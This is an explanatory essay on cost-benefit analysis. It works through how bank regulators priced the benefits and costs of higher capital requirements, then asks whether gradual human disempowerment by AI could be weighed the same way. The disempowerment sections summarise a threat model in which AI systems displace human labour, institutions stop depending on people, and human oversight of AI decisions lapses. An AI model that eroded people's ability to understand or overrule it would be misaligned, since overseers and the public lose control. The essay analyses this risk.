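# Can the harms of human disempowerment be weighed like the costs of a banking crisis? Cost-benefit analysis of bank capital rules and of harms without a price

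## What is being compared, and why does a price matter?

In a cost-benefit analysis of a public rule or project, an analyst adds up the expected gains and losses in one unit, usually money, and checks whether the gains are larger. Governments apply the method to roads, vaccination programmes and pollution limits. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, bank regulators used it to assess how much of their own money banks should have at stake. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, concluded in its *Assessment of the macroeconomic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010) that the benefits of fewer and less costly crises would outweigh the output lost to stricter rules.

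More recently, some researchers have argued that as people hand more work and decisions to AI systems, they could permanently lose their ability to influence the economy, culture and government. This loss is usually called disempowerment. A banking crisis shrinks the economy, and statisticians already measure that damage in money, but disempowerment might happen while the economy grows. A case for preventing it could take the same form as the case for bank capital only if someone can put a price on what people would lose.

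### Bank capital

A bank lends mostly other people's money. One side of its balance sheet lists its assets, such as loans, government bonds and cash. The other side lists where the money came from. Most of it is deposits and other borrowing, which the bank must repay in full. The rest is capital, the bank's own funds, which come mainly from shareholders and past profits the bank kept. The two sides always have the same total.

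People often speak of capital as money a bank holds in reserve, and Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer from 2013, warn against the phrase. Capital is a source of funding, and the bank lends it out along with everything else. (The central bank's own page for the public, *What is capital?*, still describes banks as setting aside a percentage of their assets.) What distinguishes capital is who bears a loss. Suppose a small bank, with figures invented for the purpose, has £95m of deposits and other debts, £5m of capital, and these assets:

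| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | £10m | 0% | £0m |
| Mortgages | £60m | 50% | £30m |
| Business loans | £30m | 100% | £30m |
| Total | £100m | | £60m |

If borrowers fail to repay £3m, the assets fall to £97m. The bank still owes £95m, so it can pay everyone, and its shareholders have lost £3m of their £5m. If borrowers fail to repay £6m, the bank has £94m to cover £95m of debts, so its capital is gone and it is insolvent.

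The capital ratio is a bank's capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, which are calculated by multiplying each asset by a weight for its riskiness. Here it is 5 divided by 60, or 8.3%. A simpler measure, the leverage ratio, is capital divided by all assets, with no weighting for risk, which gives 5%. If the bank moves £30m from mortgages to business loans, its risk-weighted assets rise to £75m and its capital ratio drops to 6.7%, while its leverage ratio stays at 5%.

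Capital absorbs losses that a bank did not plan for. A bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default can recover the money by charging the other 95 a little over 5% interest. That interest would not cover the losses in a slump in which twenty default at once. Yet a bank has reasons to hold little capital. Shareholders, who lose their money first, expect a higher return than lenders do. Farag and colleagues explain that lenders also expect the government to rescue a large bank, so they do not demand that it be careful. The bank keeps the profits from the extra risk, while taxpayers bear part of the losses.

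According to the Bank of England, the banking system had too little capital in 2008, the government had to bail out several British banks, and the country went into its deepest recession for 80 years. Lending stopped, a million more people were out of work, and wages fell 5% below their 2007 level. Many banks also relied on short-term borrowing that investors could withdraw within days. The two problems make each other worse, because lenders withdraw their money from a bank when they doubt it has enough capital.

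When a regulator demands a higher capital ratio, a bank can meet it by issuing shares, keeping its profits, or making fewer and safer loans. These responses may make credit more expensive or harder to get, which is the cost side of the calculation. Regulators still adjust the balance. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recently cut its benchmark for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity, by one percentage point to about 13% of risk-weighted assets.

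### How a future harm becomes a sum of money

If a river town of 10,000 households faces a 2% chance each year of a flood doing £50m of damage, the expected value of the loss is its probability times its size, or £1m a year. A barrier that cut the chance to 0.5% would reduce the expected loss to £250,000, saving £750,000 a year. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, prescribes a 60-year period for infrastructure, over which the savings would come to £45m.

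An analyst would discount the £45m, because later savings count for less. The present value of a sum that arrives in year *t* is the sum divided by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate. The British rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% for the next 45, so £1,000 in year 5 counts as £842 today. At those rates the £45m is worth about £19m today. If the barrier costs £16m, the savings exceed the cost by £3m.

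Now suppose the barrier would bury a riverside meadow where the townspeople walk for free. The meadow has no market price, so an analyst who uses only market prices will enter its loss as zero. Economists fill the gap with willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to gain something or avoid a loss. They can infer it from people's choices, such as how much more they pay for houses near green space (revealed preference), or ask people in a survey (stated preference). The UK government tells its analysts to prefer the first method, since survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. If the average household would pay £400 to keep the meadow, its loss comes to £4m, and the barrier's costs now exceed its benefits by £1m, even though the flood risk is the same.

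A decision can take account of a harm that has no price. British guidance requires analysts to describe costs and benefits that they cannot express in money, such as effects on national security, and it lets a project go ahead on such grounds even when its monetised benefits fall short of its costs. But describing a harm does not change the monetised total, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

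The meadow also has instrumental value for what it brings about, such as exercise and drainage. Some residents may think it has intrinsic value too, meaning that it is worth keeping even if nobody walks there. Willingness to pay combines both in one figure, while an analyst who adds up the health benefits of walking has priced only instrumental value. The distinction is awkward to apply to a vote or a say in one's own affairs, which people may value both for the decisions that result and simply for having it.

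For harms that lie decades away, the discount rate can decide the result, and governments do not agree on it. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, recommended starting at 3% for ordinary projects and at 1.5% for those that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness. The Treasury has since said it will cut the main rate to 3%, according to a report carried by WDEZ, with full details due at the budget on 28 October. In the United States, federal guidance of 2023 brought the central rate down to 2% from 3% and dropped a second rate of 7%, as Pizer and Prest (2025), in *Circular A-4*, describe. The White House budget office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). Applied to the same loss of one billion,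 in pounds or dollars, 50 years from now, the rates give very different answers:

| Guidance | Discount rate | Value today of a loss of 1 billion in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, higher rate | 7% | 34 million |
| UK, current | 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | 197 million |
| US, 2003 version, lower rate | 3% | 228 million |
| UK, Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 3%, then 2.5% after year 30 | 251 million |
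| US, 2023 version | 2% | 372 million |
| UK, Freeman and Groom, protection against severe shocks | 1.5%, then 1% after year 30 | 524 million |

Even a loss that never ends has a finite present value under a constant discount rate. A loss of £1bn every year for ever, discounted at 3%, comes to about £33bn. But we can calculate that figure only if we can put a value on the loss in a single year.

### Disempowerment

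Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system or its owner suddenly seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that requires no malicious actor. It starts from the claim that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that institutions cannot run without people, and so have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate.

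In the economy, this dependence is mutual. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because she has wages to spend. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want. This could happen without any firm intending it, because a company that insisted on human judgement at every step would lose business to one that did not.

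States, too, need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Police officers can refuse an order, and a government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less attentive to their populations, as a hint of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A state that taxed AI companies and policed with AI systems would need them even less. The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas have always depended on human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas.

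Kulveit and colleagues think that using one system to correct another can backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power. But they would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes.

It is unclear how far to believe this. Rentier states show that dependence affects how governments behave, but even those states need human soldiers and clerks, and no society has yet run without human participation. The authors concede that this makes the effect hard to see. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming, openly or not, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes an earlier stage that requires less capable AI. People will probably compete first against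 teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output strays from human values, important work begins to drift from those values before AI fully replaces anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs inside a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts either kind as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Parliaments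 and company boards could keep their formal authority throughout.

### Three losses

"Influence" covers several things, and people can lose one without losing the others. Human agency is a person's ability to make and act on their own decisions. Democratic responsiveness is the degree to which government decisions follow what citizens want. Oversight is the ability of people to understand, check and overrule what an institution or an AI system does.

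A welfare office can illustrate the differences between losing oversight, responsiveness and agency. If an AI system decides claims and no official can work out why it refused one, or reverse the refusal, oversight is lost, even if voters would have made the same decisions. If ministers cut benefits against the public's wishes and face no consequences because their revenue comes from data centres, responsiveness is lost, even if every official understands what the system did. A claimant who lets an AI assistant choose where she lives and what work she looks for has given up agency, even if her country's elections work well.

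Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, where citizens can no longer follow or contest what the government does. Private life there might be as free as ever, but the government would be less responsive to citizens, and they would have less oversight of it. A single score for "human influence" would hide this difference.

### Where the two cases part

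For a banking crisis, the expected cost is the yearly probability of a crisis multiplied by the output lost if one happens. If a rule lowers that probability, the benefit is already in money, so the analyst can compare it with the output lost because credit becomes more expensive. Output is usually the wrong measure for comparing projects, and the UK government tells analysts to leave GDP out because most projects are too small to affect it. Bank capital rules are an exception because a crisis affects GDP a great deal.

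When the same formula is applied to disempowerment, the problem is in the second term. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in the relative case the economy would look healthy by the usual measures, with rapid growth. If output does not fall, the expected loss of output is zero, whether the probability of disempowerment is 1% or 90%. Some would say zero is the right answer, since it is disputed whether people who grow richer while losing relative power are harmed at all, but the formula gives zero without any argument for that view.

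Discounting may add to the imbalance. Freeman and Groom reserve their lower discount rate for projects whose benefits are largest when the economy is in acute decline. Bank capital plausibly qualifies, but by their wording a safeguard against people losing influence during an economic boom would not.

The cost of safeguards against disempowerment is easy to state in money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue, and they accept that these will often sacrifice economic value. A rule that cost 0.1% of GDP a year would enter the calculation at that figure. They propose other measures for what the rule protects, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. Analysts could measure these with some effort, but the results would not be in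 pounds.

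## How did regulators calculate that more bank capital was worth its cost?

The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (August 2010) estimated how much output more bank capital would save by preventing crises and how much it would lose by making credit more expensive. The working group of central bankers and supervisors that produced it compared two settled states of the economy, one in which banks had finished adjusting to higher requirements and one in which they carried on as before the reform. The group expressed every gain and loss as a percentage of a year's output (GDP).

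The group defined capital narrowly as tangible common equity, which is ordinary shareholders' funds minus goodwill and other intangible assets. It divided this by risk-weighted assets as the older Basel rules defined them. Banks had historically had a ratio of about 7% by this measure, so the group started there and estimated the effect of each additional percentage point.

### How often crises happen

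The group took its crisis counts from two published lists. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff counted 34 banking crises in the committee's member countries between 1985 and 2009, and Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia counted 24. Dividing these counts by roughly 650 country-years (one country for one year) gives a crisis frequency of 5.2% a year on the longer list and 3.6% on the shorter one. The group settled on about 4.5%, or one crisis per country every 22 years.

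The lists differ because economists disagree about what counts as a banking crisis and when each one began. Reinhart and Rogoff list British crises in 1991, 1995 and 2007, while Laeven and Valencia list only the last. Laeven and Valencia include the American savings and loan crisis, which they date to 1988, but Reinhart and Rogoff date it to 1984, before the period starts. A longer period would have given a lower frequency, because governments regulated finance very heavily from the Second World War until the 1970s or 1980s, and there were no banking crises in those years.

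### What one crisis costs

To measure the loss from a crisis, economists extend the path GDP was following beforehand and add up the yearly gaps between that path and actual GDP. The total depends mostly on whether the economy ever catches up to the earlier path. Four of the estimates that the Basel Committee collected treat the damage as temporary. They range from 16% to 21% of one year's pre-crisis GDP, with a median of 19%.

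Other studies allow for an economy that returns to its old growth rate but stays on a lower path, so the loss recurs every year. Discounted at the group's rate of 5%, a loss that starts now and recurs every year forever equals 21 times one year's loss. Output that stays 3% below its old path therefore costs 63% of a year's GDP, and output that stays 7.5% below costs about 158%. The median is 158% for the nine estimates that allow for permanent damage and 63% for all 13 estimates.

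The median of the 13 numbers is the seventh, which comes from a 2005 study by John Boyd, Sungkyu Kwak and Bruce Smith that used only recorded GDP figures. When the same economists projected GDP into the future, their average loss rose to 302% of a year's GDP. Estimates for single crises vary even more. On the more cautious method, using only recorded figures, Spain's crisis of the late 1970s cost 186% of a year's GDP, Japan's in the 1990s cost 56%, and the American one of the 1980s cost nothing. Raising the discount rate from 2.5% to 10% lowers the overall median only from 82% to 50%.

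A recession can bring down banks, in which case some of the lost output would have disappeared anyway. Glenn Hoggarth, Ricardo Reis and Victoria Saporta tested for this by matching countries that had crises with similar countries that had none, and the average loss fell only from 16% to 13%. Carlos Ramírez compared Nebraska, where many banks failed in the banking panic of the 1890s, with West Virginia, where none did. After controlling for other differences, he found that Nebraska's economy grew about 1% a year more slowly from 1900 to 1930.

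Even so, the group put less weight on the 158% figure. The longer a shortfall lasts, the more likely it is to have another cause, such as a slowdown in productivity that may have helped bring on the crisis. This was a cautious choice in 2010, as Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had just estimated the worldwide cost of the 2007–09 crisis at between 90% and 350% of a year's world GDP.

With one crisis every 22 years, the expected cost per year is 4.5% of the loss from a crisis. That is about 0.9% of GDP if a crisis costs 19% of GDP, 2.8% if it costs 63%, and 7.1% if it costs 158%. The benefit of a rule that prevented every banking crisis could be no larger than this.

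### How much safer each point of capital makes the system

A bank with more capital can survive larger losses. It is harder to say how much the extra capital reduces the chance of a system-wide crisis, and the group used three kinds of model to estimate this.

Reduced-form models are based on statistical patterns in past crises. Researchers at Britain's Financial Services Authority and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research used data from 14 rich countries from 1980 to 2008 to fit an equation that predicts whether a crisis occurs in a given year. Its inputs are banks' capital and liquid assets, house price growth and the country's current account balance, all from earlier years. Using earlier data reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of a crisis for a cause, since a crisis also destroys capital. In their equation, raising capital by one percentage point of total assets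 cuts the odds of a crisis by about 29%. The Bank of Japan supplied two more models of this type.

Portfolio models treat the banking system like a bundle of risky bonds. A Bank of England team used swings in the share prices of the five largest British banks to infer how much the value of each bank's assets varies, and from that how often the assets would lose enough value to use up the bank's capital. Banks tend to fail together because their assets lose value at the same time and because they lend to one another. The team counted a crisis whenever at least two of the five failed at once. In a model from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, four failures among the 51 largest banks in the world count as a crisis. A third model covers the same 51 banks but estimates each one's chance of failing from the records of more than 110 banks.

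The Bank of Canada's stress test simulates the effect of a severe recession on six Canadian banks. A bank whose capital falls too low sells assets quickly, their price drops, and other banks that own similar assets have to record losses. At a capital ratio of 7%, the chance that two or more banks default is 4.7%; at 8% it is 1.7%, and at 9% it is 0.1%. These probabilities assume the recession has already struck, whereas the other models estimate the risk in an average year, so the group left the stress test out of its averages.

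| Capital ratio | Yearly probability of a crisis (average of six models) | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 11% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 12% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| 14% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

At a 7% capital ratio, the models' average is almost the same as the 4.5% from counting crises. The match is partly built into the reduced-form models, because researchers fitted them to past crises. The portfolio models' average of 5.1% is more reassuring, because those models rely mainly on market prices and banks' accounts.

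At a capital ratio of 10%, the highest crisis probability from the individual models is nine times the lowest. In all of them, though, each extra point of capital brings a smaller benefit. Raising the ratio from 7% to 8% cuts the probability of a crisis by 1.6 percentage points, while raising it from 10% to 11% cuts it by 0.4, because extra capital does little for a bank that is already far from insolvency. The Basel Committee warned that how quickly the benefit shrinks is very hard to estimate. The Bank of England and BIS models also assume that banks do not take bigger risks in response to a higher requirement. If banks did, the probability of a crisis would fall more slowly as capital rose.

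Most of the six models also measure capital against total assets, so the group converted their results into risk-weighted ratios using data from American and euro-area banks. The conversion is rough because a risk-weighted ratio of 6% corresponds to shareholders' equity of 5.3% of total assets at American banks but only 3.3% at euro-area banks. The group generally used the average.

### What the extra capital costs

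Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders, and in many countries banks can deduct interest from their taxable profits, so replacing debt with capital raises a bank's costs. A companion report, the Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), gives a simple example in which a bank pays 5% on its deposits and debts and 15% on its capital. If the bank replaces debt worth 1% of its balance sheet with capital, it pays 10 percentage points more on that 1%, which adds 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points, to its average cost of funds. Because loans make up two thirds of its assets, it must raise its loan rates by 15 basis points to recover this from borrowers alone.

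The Basel Committee made a fuller version of the same calculation. Its working group built a model of a typical bank for each of 13 countries from the accounts of 6,660 banks between 1993 and 2007, when the average return on equity was 14.8%. Because risk-weighted assets were about half of total assets, raising the capital ratio by one percentage point meant replacing debt worth about 0.5% of total assets with equity. Each extra point widened the gap between loan rates and the bank's own borrowing costs by a median of 13 basis points, or £260 a year on a £200,000 loan. In the middle half of the countries, the increase was between 9 and 19 basis points.

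These figures are probably too high, because the group assumed that banks would pass the full cost on to borrowers. A typical bank could cover the cost of an extra point of capital by cutting its operating expenses by 3.5%, or by letting its return on equity drop by 1.9 points. The group also assumed that shareholders and lenders would demand the same return from a safer bank. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, under idealised conditions, changing the mix of debt and equity does not change a firm's total cost of funds, because both become cheaper as the firm becomes safer. If that held for banks, the only cost of extra capital would be losing some of the tax advantage of debt.

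Anil Kashyap, Jeremy Stein and Samuel Hanson found that American banks came fairly close to this. They estimated that raising equity by four points of total assets would add between 10 and 18 basis points to a bank's funding costs. That increase equals more than seven points of risk-weighted assets, which would add nearly 100 basis points to loan rates by the group's method. The two estimates measure slightly different things, since the first applies to all of a bank's funding and the second to its loans, but the gap is large. Assuming a return on equity of 10% instead of 14.8% lowers the group's own estimate from 13 to 7 basis points per point of capital.

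The group then estimated the effect on output with 13 macroeconomic models, feeding the higher loan rates into those that did not include bank capital directly. When loans cost more, firms invest less, workers have less equipment, and output settles on a slightly lower path that grows at the same rate as before. The median loss was 0.20% of output for two extra points of capital, 0.33% for four and 0.50% for six. Dividing each loss by its number of points and averaging the results gives 0.09% per point, with a range across models of 0.02% to 0.35%. Because the loss rises roughly in proportion to the added capital, the group used 0.09% for every point, however much capital banks already had.

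### The sum

If regulators raise the capital ratio from 7% to 10%, the probability of a crisis falls by 3.2 points, from 4.6% to 1.4%. If a crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP, the benefit is 3.2% times 0.63, or about 2.0% of GDP a year. Each point of capital costs 0.09% of GDP a year, so three points cost 0.27%. The net gain is about 1.7% of GDP a year, and the benefit is more than seven times the cost. The Basel Committee's own figure for the benefit is 1.98%, and the difference arises because the published probabilities are rounded to one decimal place.

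The group counted losses that last for decades when it valued one year's reduction in risk, and it explained this by comparing the rule to a museum's security system. The museum pays its guards every year to make a burglary less likely that year, but a stolen painting may be gone for good, so each year's wages reduce the chance of a lasting loss.

Each extra point of capital costs the same but brings less benefit than the one before, so beyond some ratio more capital is not worth its cost. The next table shows what each extra point adds, as a percentage of yearly GDP, calculated from the group's published totals.

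| Rise in capital ratio | Extra benefit if a crisis costs 19% | Extra benefit if a crisis costs 63% | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 8% to 9% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 9% to 10% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 10% to 11% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 11% to 12% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 12% to 13% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 13% to 14% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 14% to 15% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

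If crises do only temporary damage, the net gain is largest at a capital ratio of about 10%, where it is 0.33% of GDP a year, though the step up from 9% is only just worth taking. If a crisis costs 63% of GDP, the net gain is largest at 13%, where it is 1.96% of GDP a year. If a crisis costs 158% of GDP, the net gain is still rising when the ratio reaches 15%, the highest in the group's table.

The best ratio is less precise than it looks. With the 63% loss, the net gain is 1.94% of GDP at a ratio of 12%, 1.95% at 14% and 1.92% at 15%, so a regulator who missed the best ratio by a point or two would lose almost nothing. Setting the ratio too low is a more expensive mistake than setting it too high, since the net gain at 8% is only 0.87%. The group said that it aimed to find the range over which benefits exceed costs, and that regulators should not derive a particular requirement from its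 figures. One can also start from the cost of a rule and calculate the smallest crisis loss that would justify it.

These results leave out the committee's other proposal, a liquidity rule that would make banks fund their long-term assets with money that investors cannot quickly withdraw. The group estimated that meeting this rule would cost a further 0.08% of output. In the three models that include liquid assets, the rule would cut the probability of a crisis at a 7% capital ratio from 4.1% to 3.3%. With the rule, the best capital ratio drops to 9% if a crisis costs 19%, and stays at 13% if it costs 63%.

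The group also left out several effects that it could not estimate well or add to the total. Some of these omissions understate the benefits of the rules. More capital should make ordinary booms and slumps milder, and in the group's simulations two extra percentage points of capital reduced the usual swings in output by about 2%. Past losses would also have been larger if governments had not rescued banks, so they understate what an unaided crisis would cost. Other omissions make the rules look better than they are. Crises often follow booms, and an economist who assumes the boom would have continued will overstate the output lost in the crisis. Risky lending may also move from banks to firms outside the rules.

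Andrew Cornford, a former economist at the UN's trade and development agency, pointed out in *Macroeconomic effects of Basel III* (2010) that the data and models came from developed countries and a minority of the more advanced emerging economies, so the results might not hold elsewhere.

### The cost of getting there

The long-term calculation starts after banks have adjusted, but the adjustment also has a cost. If banks have to raise their capital ratios quickly, they may cut lending, because that is faster than building up profits. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group, a body of modellers from central banks and regulators in 15 countries, estimated this cost separately. Its interim report of August 2010 found that raising capital ratios by one percentage point over four years would reduce GDP by at most 0.19%, relative to what it would otherwise have been. GDP would reach this low point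 after four and a half years and then begin to recover.

By December, regulators had agreed on an eight-year transition, and the Macroeconomic Assessment Group ran 97 simulations of it for its final report. Under new, stricter definitions, large international banks had an average capital ratio of 5.7%, and the agreed standard was 7%. (Because of the new definitions, this is not the same 7% as the starting point of the long-term calculation.) Each point of increase lowered GDP by up to 0.17%, so closing the 1.3-point gap would leave GDP 0.22% below its previous path after nearly nine years. Growth would be 0.03 percentage points a year slower until then and slightly faster afterwards.

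The Institute of International Finance, which represents big banks, calculated that two extra points of capital, with some other reforms, would leave GDP in the United States, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower after five years. That was about eight times the regulators' equivalent estimate of 0.38%. The industry's economists assumed that without the reform banks would go back to borrowing as heavily as they had just before the crisis, and that shareholders would want higher returns as government support weakened.

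If regulators used the final report's peak cost of 0.17% per point for the move from 7% to 10%, instead of the long-run 0.09%, the cost would rise to 0.51% of GDP. The net gain would still be about 1.5% if a crisis costs 63%, but only 0.1% if it costs 19%. In the interim report, models in which banks also refuse loans they would once have made, and central banks do not cut interest rates in response, produced a median loss of 0.32% per point. At that rate, the move's costs would exceed its benefits during the transition if crises do only temporary damage. However, the transition group counted only costs, and some benefits may arrive early. Its chairman, Stephen Cecchetti of the BIS, argued that stronger standards should bring benefits from the day regulators announce them (Cecchetti (2010), in *Strengthening the financial system*).

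### Why the sum was possible

Because a crisis and more expensive credit both reduce output, the group could subtract one loss from the other without first deciding how much people mind either. But this calculation leaves out any harm that output does not capture, such as the distress of losing a home. The Bank of England again compared the growth lost to more expensive credit with the growth lost to crises when it reviewed its own benchmark in 2025.

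The calculation also required data on past crises. Between 24 and 34 crises in 25 years were enough to estimate how often they happen, and because banks in different countries had different amounts of capital, researchers could also look for a link between capital and crises. More capital ought to make crises milder as well as rarer, but the Basel Committee's working group had usable data on the severity of only ten crises. The link it found was too weak to distinguish from chance, so it assumed that capital had no effect on severity. For disempowerment by AI, there is no list of past cases to start from.

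The group also mentioned a benefit that could not be estimated from output figures. People who dislike risk will pay more to avoid a disaster than its probability times its cost, which is why households buy insurance even though insurers make a profit. A society might likewise give up more output to avoid a banking crisis than the expected loss. Estimating this premium would have required knowing how much people were willing to pay, and the group left it out of its calculation.

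## How firm were those numbers, and did they decide the rules?

In the 2010 calculation, the best capital ratio was anywhere from 10% to 15% or more. Over the following decade, economists repeated the exercise with longer records of crises and different models of the economy. Their estimates varied even more, and most were higher than the ratios regulators had chosen.

### Why a safer bank pays less for its funds

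In *Optimal Bank Capital* (2013), David Miles, Jing Yang and Gilberto Marcheggiano used almost 200 years of data on falls in national income in many countries to estimate how often banks suffer very large losses. They assumed that when income falls permanently, bank assets lose about the same percentage of their value. They concluded that banks should have capital worth about 20% of their risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators had just agreed to require.

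Much of the difference came from the cost estimates, where the Basel Committee's group had set aside Modigliani and Miller's argument. Suppose a bank with £100m of assets has £5m of capital, and pays 5% on its debt and 15% on its capital. Its funds cost £5.5m a year. If it doubles its capital to £10m and those rates stay the same, its funds cost £6m a year.

But a £1m loss on loans now destroys 10% of the shareholders' money instead of 20%. Since each pound they invest carries half the risk, they should accept half the premium over the lenders' rate, which means a return of 10% instead of 15%. The bank then pays £4.5m to lenders and £1m to shareholders, or £5.5m in total, the same as before.

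Real banks do not get the full discount, partly because debt has a tax advantage and depositors with a government guarantee do not charge less when their bank becomes safer. Miles and colleagues compared how heavily British banks borrowed with how risky investors considered their shares. They found that between 45% and 90% of the extra cost disappears. In the example, the bill would rise by between £50,000 and £275,000 instead of £500,000. Some of the remaining cost falls on the bank but not on society, because a bank that deducts less interest pays more tax, which the government can spend.

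If half of the extra cost disappears, each point of capital costs about 0.045% of GDP a year, instead of the 0.09% in the 2010 result. The best capital ratio is then 11% or 12%, up from about 10%, if crises do only temporary damage. If a crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP, the net gain is still growing at a ratio of 15%, instead of peaking at 13%.

### Estimates from 9% to 60%

Simon Firestone, Amy Lorenc and Ben Ranish, economists at the Federal Reserve, applied the 2010 method to the United States in *An Empirical Economic Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital in the US*. They allowed for newer rules that make crises less likely, and still found that the best ratio of Tier 1 capital lay between 13% and 26%. The range is wide because the answer depends on how long the damage from a crisis lasts and how much output falls when credit becomes more expensive, and economists cannot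 settle either question from the data.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis went further in *The Minneapolis Plan to End Too Big to Fail* (2017). It proposed requiring banks with more than $250bn of assets to have common equity of 23.5% of risk-weighted assets, rising over time to 38% for any bank that the Treasury still considered a danger to the financial system. Its staff estimated that the plan would cut the chance of a government bailout over the next century from 67% to 9%. Preventing bailouts is a narrower goal than limiting lost output, and it leads to a higher ratio.

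Jihad Dagher and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund asked how much capital would have absorbed banks' losses in past crises, and avoided modelling the cost of credit for most of their work. They found that 15% to 23% would have been enough in most crises in rich countries, and that capital above that range would have prevented few further failures.

In December 2025, Bank of England staff reviewed more than 70 studies published since 2015, 14 of which estimated a best capital ratio. To compare the estimates, the staff converted each into common equity, which is Tier 1 capital without the special bonds that also count towards it. The lowest estimates came from Caterina Mendicino and colleagues and from Ingo Fender and Ulf Lewrick of the BIS. The highest came from James Barth and Stephen Matteo Miller for the United States and from Almenberg and colleagues for Sweden. William Cline's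 estimate for several rich economies fell in between. Measured the same way, the Bank's own benchmark is 9.5%.

| Study | Economy | Best ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Fender and Lewrick | Basel Committee members | 9% to 11% |
| Mendicino and colleagues | Euro area | 9.4% to 10.2% |
| Firestone and colleagues | United States | 11.5% to 24.5% |
| Cline | United States, Japan and EU | 12% to 14% |
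| Dagher and colleagues | Several countries | 13.5% to 21.5% |
| Barth and Miller | United States | 18.5% to 28.5% |
| Minneapolis Fed | United States | 22% |
| Almenberg and colleagues | Sweden | 25% to 60% |

The Bank described all 14 studies as consistent with its benchmark or a higher one. The whole range is above 9.5% in twelve of them, and the ranges in the other two start just below it.

Some of the low estimates come from models that simulate a whole economy through the choices of typical households, firms and banks. These models capture knock-on effects that a simpler calculation misses, but Bank staff doubt that they suit rare disasters. Economists usually solve them by approximating small movements around a normal state, and often assume that very large shocks are almost impossible. These simplifications make crises look rarer or milder than they are, so the low figures deserve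 less weight than they have in the table.

In its 2019 literature review, *The costs and benefits of bank capital*, the Basel Committee had reached a similar conclusion about its 2010 work. It found that more capital brings net benefits over a wide range of ratios, and that the best ratio was probably similar to its first estimate or higher.

The estimates do not agree on a number, and both 10% and 25% have respectable support. But hardly any of them suggests that regulators had asked for too much.

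### What the Bank of England did with the estimates

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) first set a capital benchmark for the whole British banking system in 2015. Staff analysis suggested that a Tier 1 ratio of between 10% and 14% would do the most for long-run growth, if regulators measured risk perfectly. The FPC chose 11%, then raised it to 14%. About 2.5 points of the increase were for dangers that risk weights miss, such as a bank lending too much in one region. The other half a point was for the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that the FPC can require in a boom and release in a slump.

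The 11% already included a large deduction for resolution, a procedure governments have built since the crisis. Under it, the authorities take over a failing bank, make its shareholders and bondholders bear the losses, and keep its payments and lending going. The FPC judged that resolution would make crises rarer and cheaper, so it lowered the appropriate ratio by about 5 points, worth £95bn of capital at the time. Without the deduction, the benchmark would have been about 19%.

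No one could have estimated those 5 points from experience in 2015, because no large British bank had gone through the new procedure. In 2025 the FPC decided that events had confirmed its judgement. It pointed to the banks' growing stock of loss-absorbing debt and to the rescue in March 2023 of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm, though that was a small bank. When Credit Suisse was failing the same month, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it, with state guarantees, instead of using resolution.

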